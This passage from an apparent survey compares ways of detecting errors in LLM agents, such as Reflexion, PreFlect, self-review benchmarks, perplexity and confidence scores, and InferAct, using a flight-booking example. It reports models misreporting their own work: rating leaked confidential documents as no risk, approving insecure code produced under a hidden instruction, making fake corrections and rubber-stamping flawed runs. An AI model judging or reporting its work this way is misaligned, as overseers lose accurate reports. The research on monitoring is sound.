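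Other agents review every step. *Devil's Advocate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds a review before and after each action. Before the action, the agent prompts the model to suppose that its choice is wrong and write down what it would do instead. The model does this even if its choice is right, so these alternatives are backups and don't signal an error. After the action, the model judges whether the new page fits the current subtask, and if it doesn't, the agent goes back and tries a backup. This judgement could serve as an alarm, but in the booking example it would come after the payment. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a similar change to Reflexion itself, in which an evaluator scores the run after each action and a score of zero triggers a critique.

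*ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) replaces the agent's usual planning before each action with a description of its current state in relation to the goal. At step 4 of the booking, the agent might write that the basket contains a Basic fare while the user wants a refundable ticket. With GPT-4o, this raised the first-attempt success rate on the 134 ALFWorld tasks from 85.1% to 93.3%. Adding Reflexion with three further attempts brought it to 94.8%, so critiques written after a failure had little left to improve. ReflAct doesn't produce a verdict on whether the agent has made an error, however, so a monitor would need another model to pick out the descriptions that reveal a problem.

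Kim and colleagues also measured how much a written thought changes the probabilities that a perplexity monitor relies on. When a small Llama model wrote an ordinary thought first, the average entropy of its next action fell from 1.23 to 0.30. An incorrect thought made inappropriate actions more likely.

A reviewer can also look for new evidence. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) finds that when a model revises an answer without new information, it tends to just generate another one. In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), the model checks its answer with a search engine or by running code before it writes the critique. On HotpotQA, ChatGPT's share of exactly correct answers rose from 32.7% to 40.3% with a search engine, but only to 33.1% when the model had to invent the evidence itself. Much of this gain may come from the search engine rather than the critique, since a ReAct agent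 that could search from the start got 39.1%. When Gou and colleagues used the correct answers to identify the wrong ones and revised only those, the share rose to 44.3%, so better error detection would have helped further.

On math problems, the tool added less to the critique. ChatGPT's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.5% to 77.0% without running the code and to 78.2% with it.

The reviewer can be a separate model, but Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, found that this doesn't help if the evidence is outside what the reviewer reads. Their agent repeatedly changed a piece of work whose success depended on simulated users. It called all 54 of its changes improvements, although 56% weren't. A separate judge read the complete work, each change and its own past verdicts. Of the changes it accepted, 44% made the results worse, and it rejected 38% of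 the real improvements. On a task where the work itself showed whether it met the requirements, the same judge accepted no false improvements. This is a small pilot with one agent, but it matches the booking example, where a separate judge reading the run could notice the wrong fare but not a false fare page.

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, make the same criticism of Reflexion, that a model critiquing its own failed run rarely contradicts a tool result that is wrong but well formed. Instead, they train the agent to recover from mistakes. They restore a failed run to the point just before its first mistake, give the agent a written rule for avoiding it, and keep the new continuation if it succeeds. They then delete the rule from the training example so that the model learns to recover without it. The tool failures they inject come from 24,510 recorded error messages,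 such as timeouts. These failures are visible, so the training may not help much against a page that falsely describes a fare as refundable.

### PreFlect: reviewing the plan before acting

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PreFlect*, argue that a critique after the fact is inadequate when an action can't be undone, such as deleting an important file. In their method, a separate agent that uses the same model reviews the agent's plan before it is carried out. The reviewer gets the task, the plan, the available tools, a summary of past actions and a list of typical planning errors.

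To make the list, Wang, Cao and colleagues ran an agent three times on each of 100 training questions and kept the 32 on which it both succeeded and failed. A language model compared the successful and failed runs and produced 68 diagnoses, which it merged into four types. The researchers removed one type as too specific. The remaining three are failing to check an answer against all the conditions of the task, choosing a tool that doesn't work, and relying on search snippets without reading the pages.

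The reviewer answers "PASS" or "FAIL". If it answers "FAIL", it must also name the error, quote the relevant part of the plan and explain how the error would affect the task. Then it rewrites the plan. The agent can ask for a new plan when it gets stuck, and the reviewer checks that one too.

They tested PreFlect on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web research and other tools, and on 100 factual questions from SimpleQA. All the agents in this table use the same framework and tools:

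| Method | GAIA, GPT-4.1 | GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added reflection | 46.1% | 50.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Reflexion | 49.7% | 52.7% | 79% | 78% |
| Self-Refine | 49.7% | 50.9% | 78% | 81% |
| PreFlect | 58.2% | 59.4% | 83% | 81% |

PreFlect increased the cost of the GAIA run with GPT-4.1 by about 18%, from $46.31 to $54.48. Reviewing plans in advance explains only part of its lead. Without the option to request a new plan midway, PreFlect solved 51.5% of the GAIA questions with GPT-4.1, only three questions more than Reflexion. Without the list of typical errors, it solved 50.3%.

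### Turning a critique into an alarm

A critique is free text, and a monitor needs something that a program can act on. PreFlect's output suggests three possibilities: a verdict, the location of the error, and a rewritten plan. In the booking example, a reviewer could provide each of them just before the payment at step 5 or after the run has ended:

| Alarm | Before the payment | After the run |
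|---|---|---|
| Verdict: "FAIL" | The program holds the payment | The user learns that the ticket is not refundable |
| Named step: "step 3" | The agent returns to the fare page and selects Flex | A developer learns where the run went wrong |
| Rewritten plan | The next action changes from paying to going back | The agent checks the fare rules on its next booking |

A verdict is the easiest form of critique to use, but it has no threshold to adjust. A developer could ask for the verdict five times, use the share of "FAIL" answers as a score, and then also compute an AUROC.

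Knowing which step failed is more useful for repairs, but that step is harder to extract from the critique. For example, "I should have read the fare rules" could refer to step 2, where the agent opened the fares, or to step 3, where it ignored them. The prompt would have to ask for a step number.

When the reviewer rewrites the plan, a program can flag a possible error by comparing the new plan with the original. Models often reword text, so a word-for-word comparison would nearly always find a difference. Comparing only the next action avoids this problem. If the old plan continues with the payment and the new one returns to the fare page, the program should hold the payment. However, the reviewer might suggest a harmless step first, such as adding a frequent-flyer number, which would trigger a false alarm.

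The original Reflexion prompt isn't suitable for any of this because it tells the model that the attempt has failed, so the model would have to explain a failure even if the booking was correct. A monitor needs a prompt that allows the answer "no error". Reflexion's last step, trying the task again, is also a problem because it assumes that the environment resets. An agent that repeated the booking would buy a second ticket.

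PreFlect creates a different difficulty because it could raise an alarm before the agent has made a mistake. It could review the plan before step 1, when the agent hasn't seen any fares. If the plan is "find a flight, choose a fare, pay", the reviewer might object that it doesn't check whether the fare is refundable. Adding that check could prevent the mistake at step 3.

### When the reviewer objects to most plans

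With GPT-4.1 on GAIA, PreFlect's reviewer judged 74.44% of the updated plans to be risky. About 65% of the errors it named were missing checks of the task's conditions, and 33% were poor choices of tool. Wang, Cao and colleagues conclude that the agent's short plans leave out important details. They don't report whether the flagged plans would have failed, so the reviewer may object too often. For example, it could flag a short plan for not mentioning a check that the agent would have made anyway.

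A rough calculation shows how little the rate reveals about accuracy. Suppose that 54% of the plans would lead to failure, which is the share of GAIA questions that the agent without PreFlect got wrong:

| Reviewer that flags 74.44% of plans | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 100% | 72% | 45% |
| Random | 74% | 54% | 74% |

Both reviewers would flag the same number of plans. Agents often update a plan when they are already in trouble, so the true share of bad plans may be higher than 54%. If so, the best possible reviewer would do better. Only labels for the individual plans could show where PreFlect's reviewer falls between the two.

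At this rate, the verdict would be almost useless for identifying bad runs. PreFlect forces the agent to update its plan at least twice in the first 12 steps. If the verdicts were independent, the chance of at least one "FAIL" in two updates would be 1 − 0.2556², or 93%.

PreFlect can tolerate many false alarms because each one takes only a few model calls and perhaps an unnecessary rewrite. A person who had to approve every flagged plan would have to read three out of four plans. It is unclear whether the verdict helps even in PreFlect, because Wang, Cao and colleagues did not test a version that rewrites every plan without a verdict.

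## Why agents miss their own errors when they review them

Reflexion, Self-Refine and PreFlect all rely on a model recognizing mistakes in its own work. The model must be able to detect that something is wrong, locate the step where it went wrong, and explain what was wrong with that step. In the booking example, it would have to detect that the ticket doesn't match the request, trace the error to step 3, and explain that the agent chose a fare without comparing the fare rules with the request.

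A monitor doesn't always have to locate and explain an error as well as notice it. Noticing the error is enough to hold a payment, but sending the agent back to the fare page also requires locating it. A note for the next booking has to explain the error, because "be careful at step 3" doesn't help on another airline's website.

### What the first tests found

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) tested two ways to decide when a model should stop revising its answer. In the first, a program checked each answer against the correct one and ended the revision as soon as they matched, as in Shinn and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment. With this help, GPT-4 reached 97.5% on GSM8K and 59.0% on HotpotQA. In the second, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer, and revision lowered the accuracy of every model on every benchmark.

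Some invented numbers show how this can happen even when reviews fix many errors. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and reviewing its answers leads it to fix 30% of the wrong ones and spoil 10% of the right ones. It gains 6 answers and loses 8, so it ends with 78. If a program protects the right answers, the same reviews bring it to 86. For a model with accuracy a, reviewing helps only if

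fix rate / spoil rate > a / (1 − a)

A more accurate agent needs a more selective reviewer, because the fix rate has to be more than 4 times the spoil rate at 80% accuracy and more than 19 times at 95%.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding and fixing mistakes separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They told models where their mistake was and had them redo their reasoning from that point. This improved results on all five reasoning tasks, so they concluded that the models were poor at finding logical mistakes rather than at correcting them. But telling a model where its mistake is also tells it that there is one, so this experiment can't distinguish failing to notice that a mistake exists from failing to locate it.

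### Noticing, locating and explaining in agent runs

In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the three abilities separately on 1,821 recorded agent runs. Two AI models labelled the failures, and a human expert settled their disagreements about the important failures. GPT-4.1 and the open model Qwen3-32B then reviewed the runs.

To test locating, they asked the reviewer which steps contained the failure. The score is the number of steps that the reviewer's range shares with the labelled range, divided by the number of steps in either. If the failure spans steps 3 to 5 and the reviewer names steps 3 to 6, the score is 3/4. To test explaining, they gave the reviewer the correct steps and asked for a one-sentence description of the mistake, which another model graded from 0 to 1. The table also shows the results for group travel planning, the task most like the flight booking:

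| Ability | Qwen3-32B, all runs | GPT-4.1, all runs | Qwen3-32B, travel | GPT-4.1, travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing (accuracy) | 94.9% | 94.1% | 60.4% | 66.0% |
| Locating (overlap) | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Explaining (grade) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

They also applied the three questions in sequence, so a review passed only if it noticed the failure, located it with an overlap of at least 0.6 and explained it correctly. Both models passed on fewer than 30% of the runs.

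The high scores for noticing errors are weak evidence that agents can detect them. The researchers asked whether the agent's performance had room for improvement, but they had kept only runs that added a new failure to the collection, so a reviewer that always answered "yes" would have scored close to 100%. The test also can't measure false alarms, because it included no sound runs.

The travel results, from only 91 runs, are less encouraging for the booking example. The errors were subtler, and the reviewers saw no room for improvement in more than a third of the runs. Locating the errors was easier because the runs averaged only 6.5 steps, but the explanations were mostly wrong even when the reviewer already had the correct steps. In all six tasks, the runs came from a mix of models and agent designs, so the benchmark measures how well a model reviews agent runs in general rather than how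 well it reviews its own.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether correctly reviewing a failure helps an agent avoid a similar one later. They gave the agent the record of a failure, plus other runs, and had it continue a new run from just before a similar failure. For mistakes in a single step, agents avoided the new failure in 48.5% of cases where the model had correctly noticed, located and explained the original, and in 39.6% of cases where it had not located the original. Where the model had found the right steps but explained them wrongly, the rate was only about 21%, calculated from the published figures. A wrong explanation may therefore be worse than none, although failures that are hard to explain may also be hard to avoid.

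### Reviews that approve almost everything

A reviewer can also fail by finding nothing wrong. *ReFlect* (Huang, 2026), a different system from ReflAct, had agents stop every three steps and go through a checklist covering the state of the task, contradictions, unsupported assumptions, the direction of the work and what to do next. The agents, which used the open models Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, worked on math, logic, finance, science papers, household planning and software.

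An audit of 100 of these reviews written by Qwen found that 90 were stock statements that everything was on track. Only 8 identified a real problem or led to a change of course. The reviews changed the final answer in one of 60 Qwen runs, from one wrong answer to another, and in none of 60 Llama runs.

Some approvals were justified because the work was sound. In household planning, for example, Qwen's plans contained 93% of the right actions on average. The approvals are harder to justify in math, where Qwen got none of the ten competition problems right with the checklist, but 70% of its reviews of that work raised no issue. A few of these reviews may have covered early steps that were still correct.

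Huang also tested 24 ways of having a model check finished answers, some of which used code or a second model. These checks accepted between 76% and 98% of the wrong answers, so their recall as error detectors would have been at most 24%.

These results seem to contradict BenchTrace, where the reviewers nearly always found something to improve. The wording of the question may explain much of the difference. A model asked "is there room for improvement?" about a failed run has good reason to answer yes, while one filling in a checklist halfway through its own work can easily write "no contradictions" and continue. To find out whether either answer depends on the quality of the work, a developer would need to test the same question on both sound and faulty runs.

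### False explanations that stay in memory

Reflexion stores the agent's critiques for later attempts, so a wrong explanation can affect more than one run. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) looked for this in existing logs of a Reflexion agent that used GPT-3.5. The agent had written at least one critique for 50 of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld. For 16 of those 50, at least half of the critiques after the first were near-copies of earlier ones.

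None of the 121 critiques for those 16 tasks named the right object. In one task, the agent had to put a cooled mug in the coffee machine. All 14 of its critiques were about a tomato and a microwave, although it received the correct instructions at the start of every attempt.

The zero out of 121 could be a data error. The researchers took the right object from the name of each task's file, so matching critiques to the wrong files would produce the same result. When they reran the 16 tasks with the newer model GPT-4o-mini, every critique named the right object. The newer agent still repeated itself and solved only 2 of the 16 tasks in ten attempts.

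To test whether the false notes caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues also erased the GPT-3.5 agent's memory before each attempt. The agent then solved two of the 16 tasks on the first attempt; those two had taken 7 and 8 attempts in the original logs. It didn't solve the other 14 in ten attempts, so false notes can't be the only cause of those failures. For the original runs, the paper's table gives ten attempts or fewer for 12 of the 16 tasks, but its text says the agent solved none of the 16 within ten attempts. If the table is right, the agent did better with its false notes than with no notes, which would undercut the claim that the notes did harm.

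Critiques can also be true without explaining why an attempt failed. In WebShop, the simulated store, 56% of the repetitive critiques described a symptom, such as clicking the wrong item, without identifying whether the size, color or price was the problem. The agent's only feedback was that the attempt had failed, and many different mistakes could have caused that.

Dong and colleagues found that Reflexion can do worse than no reflection on long tasks. On VitaBench, which had the longest tasks in their study, the open model Qwen3-8B scored 11.4 by itself and 6.8 with Reflexion. About three quarters of the drop came from one of the benchmark's four categories. Reflexion still raised the average score across all five benchmarks from 40.2 to 44.7.

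They blame the weakness described earlier, that a model's critique rarely contradicts a wrong but well-formed tool result. Some of their data doesn't fit this explanation. In a version of VitaBench with disturbed tool results, Reflexion scored 7.8 and the plain model 3.3. With disturbed user messages, Reflexion scored 0.2 and the plain model 5.5.

### What changed with reasoning models

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, and they often check their work or try another solution without a prompt to do so. This looks like the skill that earlier models lacked. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE* (short for "Forest of Errors"), tested whether the later solutions in such a chain correct the first one. They used AIME25, a set of competition math problems, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The table leaves out the cases in which both the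 first and the later solutions were right:

| Model and questions | Right first, wrong later | Wrong both times | Wrong first, right later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, AIME25 | 13.0% | 79.9% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA-Diamond | 14.1% | 82.8% | 3.1% |
| Llama-distilled-70B, AIME25 | 18.8% | 75.4% | 5.8% |
| Llama-distilled-70B, GPQA-Diamond | 21.2% | 77.9% | 0.9% |

When the first solution was wrong, later ones corrected it only 1% to 8% of the time in these four tests. In every row of the table, later solutions changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The table leaves out the cases needed to calculate what share of right answers became wrong. If a model is usually right at first, even a low share can outweigh the corrections, as in the earlier calculation.

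Jiang and colleagues also told the small model Qwen3-8B, while it was still reasoning, that it had made an error. During the first solution, it truly corrected the error in 67.1% of cases. In 32.4%, it made a fake correction, changing the wording but keeping the same faulty logic. During later solutions, fake corrections rose to 64.2% and the model left the error in place in another 31.1%, which leaves about 5% true corrections. So a model may fail to repair an error even after being told about it, especially when it has already built a lot of reasoning on that error. A monitor that compares the old text with the new would count a fake correction as a change.

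People seem to gain more from revising their answers than language models do. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, human annotators improved on all three tasks when they revised, by 4.7% to 17.8% on average. No language model improved consistently. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model and the strongest one tested, gained 0.6% on one task and lost 3.0% on another. The comparison is somewhat unfair on the task where R1 gained, because it already had 94.8% of the answers right and could improve by only about five points. But that doesn't explain why models got worse on other tasks. Every model got worse on a subjective task about film ratings, where Claude lost 29.2%.

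These were mostly open models, and none is close to the current frontier. Newer models may be better reviewers, but the results show that longer reasoning doesn't by itself lead a model to correct its first answer.

### Leniency toward a model's own work

A model might miss its own errors because they are hard to see, or because it judges its own work less strictly. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, separated these two explanations by keeping the work the same and changing how they presented it. A model wrote a change to a program and rated how likely the change was to be correct. It gave the rating in the same response, in answer to a follow-up question in the same conversation, or in a new conversation where the code appeared in a user's message.

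Software tests determined which code was correct. When the model rated its code in a new conversation, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when a follow-up question asked for the rating and to 0.89 when the model gave it in the same response as the code, mainly because the model rated its faulty code higher. When a different model rated that code, the AUROC was 0.99 in all formats. The format therefore reduced accuracy only when the model had actually written the code.

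The effect was stronger in some safety tests. In one, a hidden instruction in the code led the model to write an insecure program, and the model was five times as likely to approve the program when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 right after leaking them itself.

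Telling the model "you wrote this" in a new conversation hardly changed its ratings. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason had no consistent effect either. Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the work to a new context before asking the model to judge it. A follow-up question in the same conversation takes less compute because the model can reuse its earlier computation, but it made the model's warnings less accurate in their coding test. Their conversations were short, so the effect may differ in runs with many steps.

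An AUROC of 0.89 is still high, so leniency can't explain why other reviewers miss most errors. A new context also doesn't provide new facts, so it wouldn't expose a false fare page.

Models also tend to prefer their own output when they choose between several texts. Khullar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wataoka and others that linked this preference to perplexity, because models gave higher scores to text they found more probable. If this also holds for agents' actions, self-review and perplexity would miss the same kind of error. A confident mistake has low perplexity, which would also make the agent more likely to approve it on review.

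### When models do find the mistake

Other evidence shows that models can recognize some errors, and theory suggests that this can be very useful. Suppose a task has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time. Its chance of a flawless run is 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%. If it starts over each time without learning anything, it needs about 87 attempts on average.

Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, analyze how reviews can shorten this search. If a review finds the earliest mistake, the agent can rule out every path that begins with that mistake, not just the one it tried. In their model, each possible next step has a score that determines its probability. After reviews have flagged a step n times, its score is

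new score = old score − ηn

Each flag multiplies the step's relative likelihood by e^(−η). If reviews identify the first wrong step with probability p and otherwise flag the last correct one, the best value for η is log(p/(1 − p)). With p = 0.8, each flag reduces the step's relative likelihood to a quarter. Under these assumptions, the number of attempts needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps times the number of options per step, while blind retries can require exponentially many.

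Finding late mistakes helps much less. If a reviewer flags only errors in the second half of a task until none are left there, the agent's chance of a correct first step doesn't improve during the first 2^(n/2) attempts, where n is now the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is about 1,000 attempts. A critique that identifies the payment as the mistake in the booking has this problem, because the agent could choose Basic again and only hesitate before paying.

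Wolf and colleagues tested whether models can find early errors by planting a single error in arithmetic and equation problems and asking a small Qwen model for the first wrong step. It often named exactly the right step, and only occasionally a much later one. Because the question implied that there was an error, the test measured whether the model could locate an error, not whether it would notice one unprompted. The researchers also found that in longer reasoning, models often returned to paths they had already rejected, which the researchers' theory assumes won't happen.

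*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) is a better test of whether models notice errors, because nobody told them the errors were there. The researchers introduced a mistake into a model's reasoning, then let the model continue. Every model recovered in some cases, sometimes with a phrase such as "Wait a minute". But when the altered reasoning was the model's own, success rates fell by an average of 61.6 percentage points. That average excludes DeepSeek-R1, the only model without a meaningful drop.

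R1 is therefore good at recovering from planted mistakes, although it gained almost nothing from a second look in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*. One possible reason is that the model often would not have made the planted mistake itself, so the mistake conflicts with what it would otherwise conclude. A natural mistake may come from a misunderstanding that the model still has when it reviews the work. If the agent in the booking example believes that Basic is refundable, it will probably still believe so in the review. Success with planted errors may therefore overstate how well an agent finds its own.

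### Where the missing information can come from

Self-correction can work if something provides what the model lacks. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a benchmark of correction methods for common-sense questions, math and code, found that they can improve accuracy. It includes methods that use outside help or additional training as well as plain self-review. These sources of help fill different gaps:

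| Source of help | What it supplies | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Failed test or error message | Evidence that a particular action failed | Mistakes that cause no visible failure |
| Search engine or second website | New facts to compare with the agent's claims | Which step caused the problem |
| New context or different reviewer | A judgment less tied to the earlier work | Facts outside the recorded run |
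| Classifier trained to find mistakes | The likely location | The explanation |
| Training on corrected runs | Familiar errors and ways to recover | Facts about the current task |

Dixit and colleagues tried the first kind of help on their 16 ALFWorld tasks. A program listed the actions that had got the response "Nothing happens" and the actions the agent had repeated, and added them to the critique prompt. The share of critiques that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, though some of this increase may be due to the prompt also restating the task. The agent solved 3 of the 16 tasks, one more than without any memory. On four programming problems, a similar program quoted the failed test. Every critique then mentioned the error, but the number of problems solved stayed at two.

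Neither program would have helped with the flight booking, where every action succeeds. The basket check suggested earlier would help if the fare data is right. If the airline's page is wrong, the agent needs a second source, such as the fare conditions in the airline's booking system.

An agent can also use code to solve the problem, which leaves less to review. In Huang's tests, none of the 24 checking methods brought average accuracy above 20.5%. Average accuracy rose to 28.0% when the model wrote Python programs for the math and finance problems and the programs were run. This improvement came from a better way of solving the problems rather than from detecting errors.

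In the 2024 published version of their paper, Tyen and colleagues report that a small classifier found reasoning mistakes better than a prompted large model. They trained the classifier on other kinds of tasks, so developers may not need labelled mistakes from their own agent's work.

Training can also improve the agent itself. Dong and colleagues trained a model on successful recoveries, which raised its VitaBench score from 11.4 to 17.5. But two other methods that train agents in simulated environments, without focusing on reflection, reached 15.8 and 16.0, so most of the gain on this benchmark may come from practice with tools in general. Dong and colleagues' model had a larger advantage across all five benchmarks. It scored 58.6, compared with 50.9 and 43.7 for those two methods and 53.6 for the best method of this kind.

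*SRPO* (2026) trains models to write better reflections. Two experts rated 100 reflections on competition math and WebShop, and judged 8% to 10% of them harmful. In 50 cases where the first attempt was wrong, the model got 52% to 58% right after reflecting. This is a far larger share than models corrected in Jiang and colleagues' tests, but the cases included only failed attempts, and some would probably have succeeded on a plain retry.

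## Comparing the three methods, and testing them against simpler rules

The experiments so far tested perplexity, Tree of Thoughts and Reflexion on different agents, tasks and labels, so an AUROC of 0.684 for perplexity in ReDAct can't be compared with a 22-point gain from Reflexion's critiques. A direct comparison would run all three on the same recorded steps, alongside simple rules such as counting steps.

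### What a fair comparison requires

A fair baseline does the same job as the new detector, with the same information and computation budget. Its threshold also has to come from data not used in the test.

The ranking of methods can depend on whether they are tested on whole runs or single steps. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) ranked 14 uncertainty scores on the same agent runs, first by how well they separated failed runs from successful ones, then by how well they picked out the steps where a correction would help. In AppWorld, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.12 for one agent and −0.41 for another. P(True) was one of the weakest scores for detecting failed runs but the most consistent at finding steps to correct. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that reviewers noticed failures more easily than they located them. A study that tests one method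 on whole runs and another on single steps could therefore rank them wrongly.

Two detectors differ most in the information they have when one is trained on labelled failures and the other gets only a prompt. The trained detector learns from the labels what the benchmark counts as a failure, which the prompted detector has to infer.

It is hard to give the three methods equal computation because perplexity needs no extra model calls, while comparing a step with three alternatives took ten calls in the booking example. A fair baseline for that ten-call method would be a reviewer that judges the step ten times and reports the share of "FAIL" verdicts. Running time also matters. In *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that running a critic model at every step made research agents 12% to 22% slower.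 When the critic ran only after an unusual entropy reading, the agents were 3% to 7% slower.

### Studies that use these methods as baselines

No published study seems to test all three methods as error detectors on the same runs. Several recent papers include one or two of them as baselines, but most measure how well the agent does its task.

*Strategist* (2026) runs Tree of Thoughts and Reflexion on the same Qwen3 models with the same tools and no internet access. This is a fair way to compare problem-solving methods, but neither baseline has to identify which steps are wrong. The baselines described also don't include perplexity.

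*AgentPSO* (2026) also includes both. Its Tree of Thoughts proposes four thoughts at a time, keeps two partial solutions and stops after three levels. The paper cites Reflexion for its "Reflection" baseline, but the baseline is a single prompt telling the model to reflect on its assumptions and possible failure points while it solves the problem. This leaves out most of Reflexion, including the failed attempt, the evaluator and the memory.

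*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives Reflexion two practice runs that a live monitor does not get. Reflexion fails the same task twice and stores its critiques, and only the third attempt counts.

*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared Reflexion with other methods that store lessons from past runs. Reflexion raised the average reward in WebShop from 0.186 to 0.295. The paper tested live monitors under a different protocol. The agent scored 0.168 with one of these monitors, AgentForesight, and 0.170 without a monitor. Task reward depends on both the alarms and the advice that follows them, so this result doesn't show whether the alarms were wrong or the agent got bad advice after correct ones.

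### Perplexity against stated confidence

The closest thing to a direct comparison of perplexity and self-assessment is by Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*. Agents built on five open models answered difficult research questions with a search tool and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. These are the AUROCs for detecting a wrong answer from the last step alone, on a set of web-research questions (BrowseComp) and a set of expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE):

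| Model | Confidence, BrowseComp | Perplexity, BrowseComp | Confidence, HLE | Perplexity, HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.921 | 0.842 | 0.801 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.904 | 0.853 | 0.763 | 0.601 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.915 | 0.816 | 0.744 | 0.692 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.906 | 0.745 | 0.862 | 0.481 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.794 | 0.575 | 0.790 | 0.547 |

With a third benchmark included, stated confidence beat perplexity in all 15 combinations of model and task. Stated confidence averaged 0.85 and perplexity about 0.67, and perplexity's score depended heavily on the model. For two of the models, each question was also run eight times to measure how much the runs disagreed. Despite the extra computation, these disagreement scores beat stated confidence only on HLE, not on the web-research questions.

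The advantage comes too late for a live monitor. Halfway through a run, no score had an average AUROC above 0.60, and even at 90% of the way all were below 0.70. Li, Yu and colleagues attribute this to changes of direction. In BrowseComp, 86.8% of runs contained at least one, with an average of 8.5 per run, and doubts about an abandoned search are weak evidence about whether the final answer is right. A user can still discard a wrong answer after the last step, but the agent booking the flight has already paid by then.

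Stated confidence did much worse in Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld tests, which used smaller models on household tasks. Its advantage over perplexity may hold only when capable models answer questions.

### InferAct and five ways to check a critical action

*Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) compares several detectors on the same problem. The models are from the GPT-4 era, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the design is still useful. A GPT-4 Turbo agent worked on three kinds of tasks, and each detector judged the run just before a critical action. The critical action was making the purchase in WebShop, submitting an answer in HotpotQA, and either cleaning, heating or cooling an object or finishing the task in ALFWorld.

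The paper's own detector, InferAct, works in two stages. It first reads the agent's actions without the user's request and infers which task the agent seems to be doing. Then it checks whether completing that task would also fulfil the real request. In the booking example, the first stage might produce "buy the cheapest ticket for this flight", and the second would find that this doesn't guarantee a refund.

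The five baselines were:

- Direct prompting: a model reads the run and answers "correct" or "incorrect".
- Self-consistency: the model does this five times and the majority decides.
- Token probability: the score is the probability the model gives to "False" when asked whether the run is right.
- Token entropy: the score is the entropy of that true-or-false answer.
- Step-by-step evaluation: the model writes down a probability that each step is correct, and a program multiplies them.

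The researchers scored the detectors by macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for faulty runs and the F1 for sound ones. The column headings give the model that acted as the detector:

| Detector | WebShop, GPT-4 Turbo | HotpotQA, GPT-4 Turbo | ALFWorld, GPT-4 Turbo | WebShop, Llama 3 70B | HotpotQA, Llama 3 70B | ALFWorld, Llama 3 70B |
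|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.400 | 0.612 | 0.609 | 0.289 | 0.538 | 0.550 |
| Self-consistency | 0.523 | 0.400 | 0.462 | 0.293 | 0.538 | 0.555 |
| Token probability | 0.540 | 0.613 | 0.749 | 0.485 | 0.456 | 0.453 |
| Token entropy | 0.536 | 0.607 | 0.551 | 0.486 | 0.456 | 0.579 |
| Step-by-step | 0.531 | 0.624 | 0.628 | 0.487 | 0.569 | 0.767 |
| InferAct (probability version) | 0.570 | 0.657 | 0.719 | 0.619 | 0.593 | 0.827 |

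The ranking changes with both the task and the model. In ALFWorld, token probability was the best detector with GPT-4 Turbo and the worst with Llama. Direct prompting came last in WebShop with both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama, but it beat both token-based scores in HotpotQA with Llama. With GPT-3.5 Turbo included as a third detector model, one of InferAct's two versions had the highest score in eight of the nine combinations of task and model.

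Some of these differences may be due to chance. The agent failed only 18 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks outright, and another 29 runs stalled and went straight to a human. The researchers tuned the thresholds on 50 cases, a small sample for setting thresholds that have to work on new runs.

The baselines' probabilities come from the detector's verdict on the run, not from the words the agent wrote, so none of the baselines is perplexity as earlier sections use the term. Token probability here is close to P(True), except that the detector can be a different model from the agent.

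The token entropy baseline is also flawed because it raises an alarm when entropy is high. Entropy is 0.69 when the detector gives a run a 50% chance of being wrong, but only 0.06 when it gives a 99% chance. The baseline therefore flags the uncertain cases and misses the runs that the detector rates as almost certainly wrong. Its scores reflect this alarm rule more than entropy itself.

The methods also used different amounts of computation. Checking one WebShop run with GPT-4 Turbo cost about 0.3 cents with direct prompting, 1.2 cents with InferAct and 1.3 cents with self-consistency. Self-consistency cost slightly more than InferAct but did worse in every column, so the extra spending alone doesn't explain InferAct's lead.

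More background knowledge can also cause false alarms. When the agent had correctly heated an apple and put it in the fridge, GPT-4 Turbo flagged a possible error because the apple might have needed slicing first.

### Models as judges of other agents

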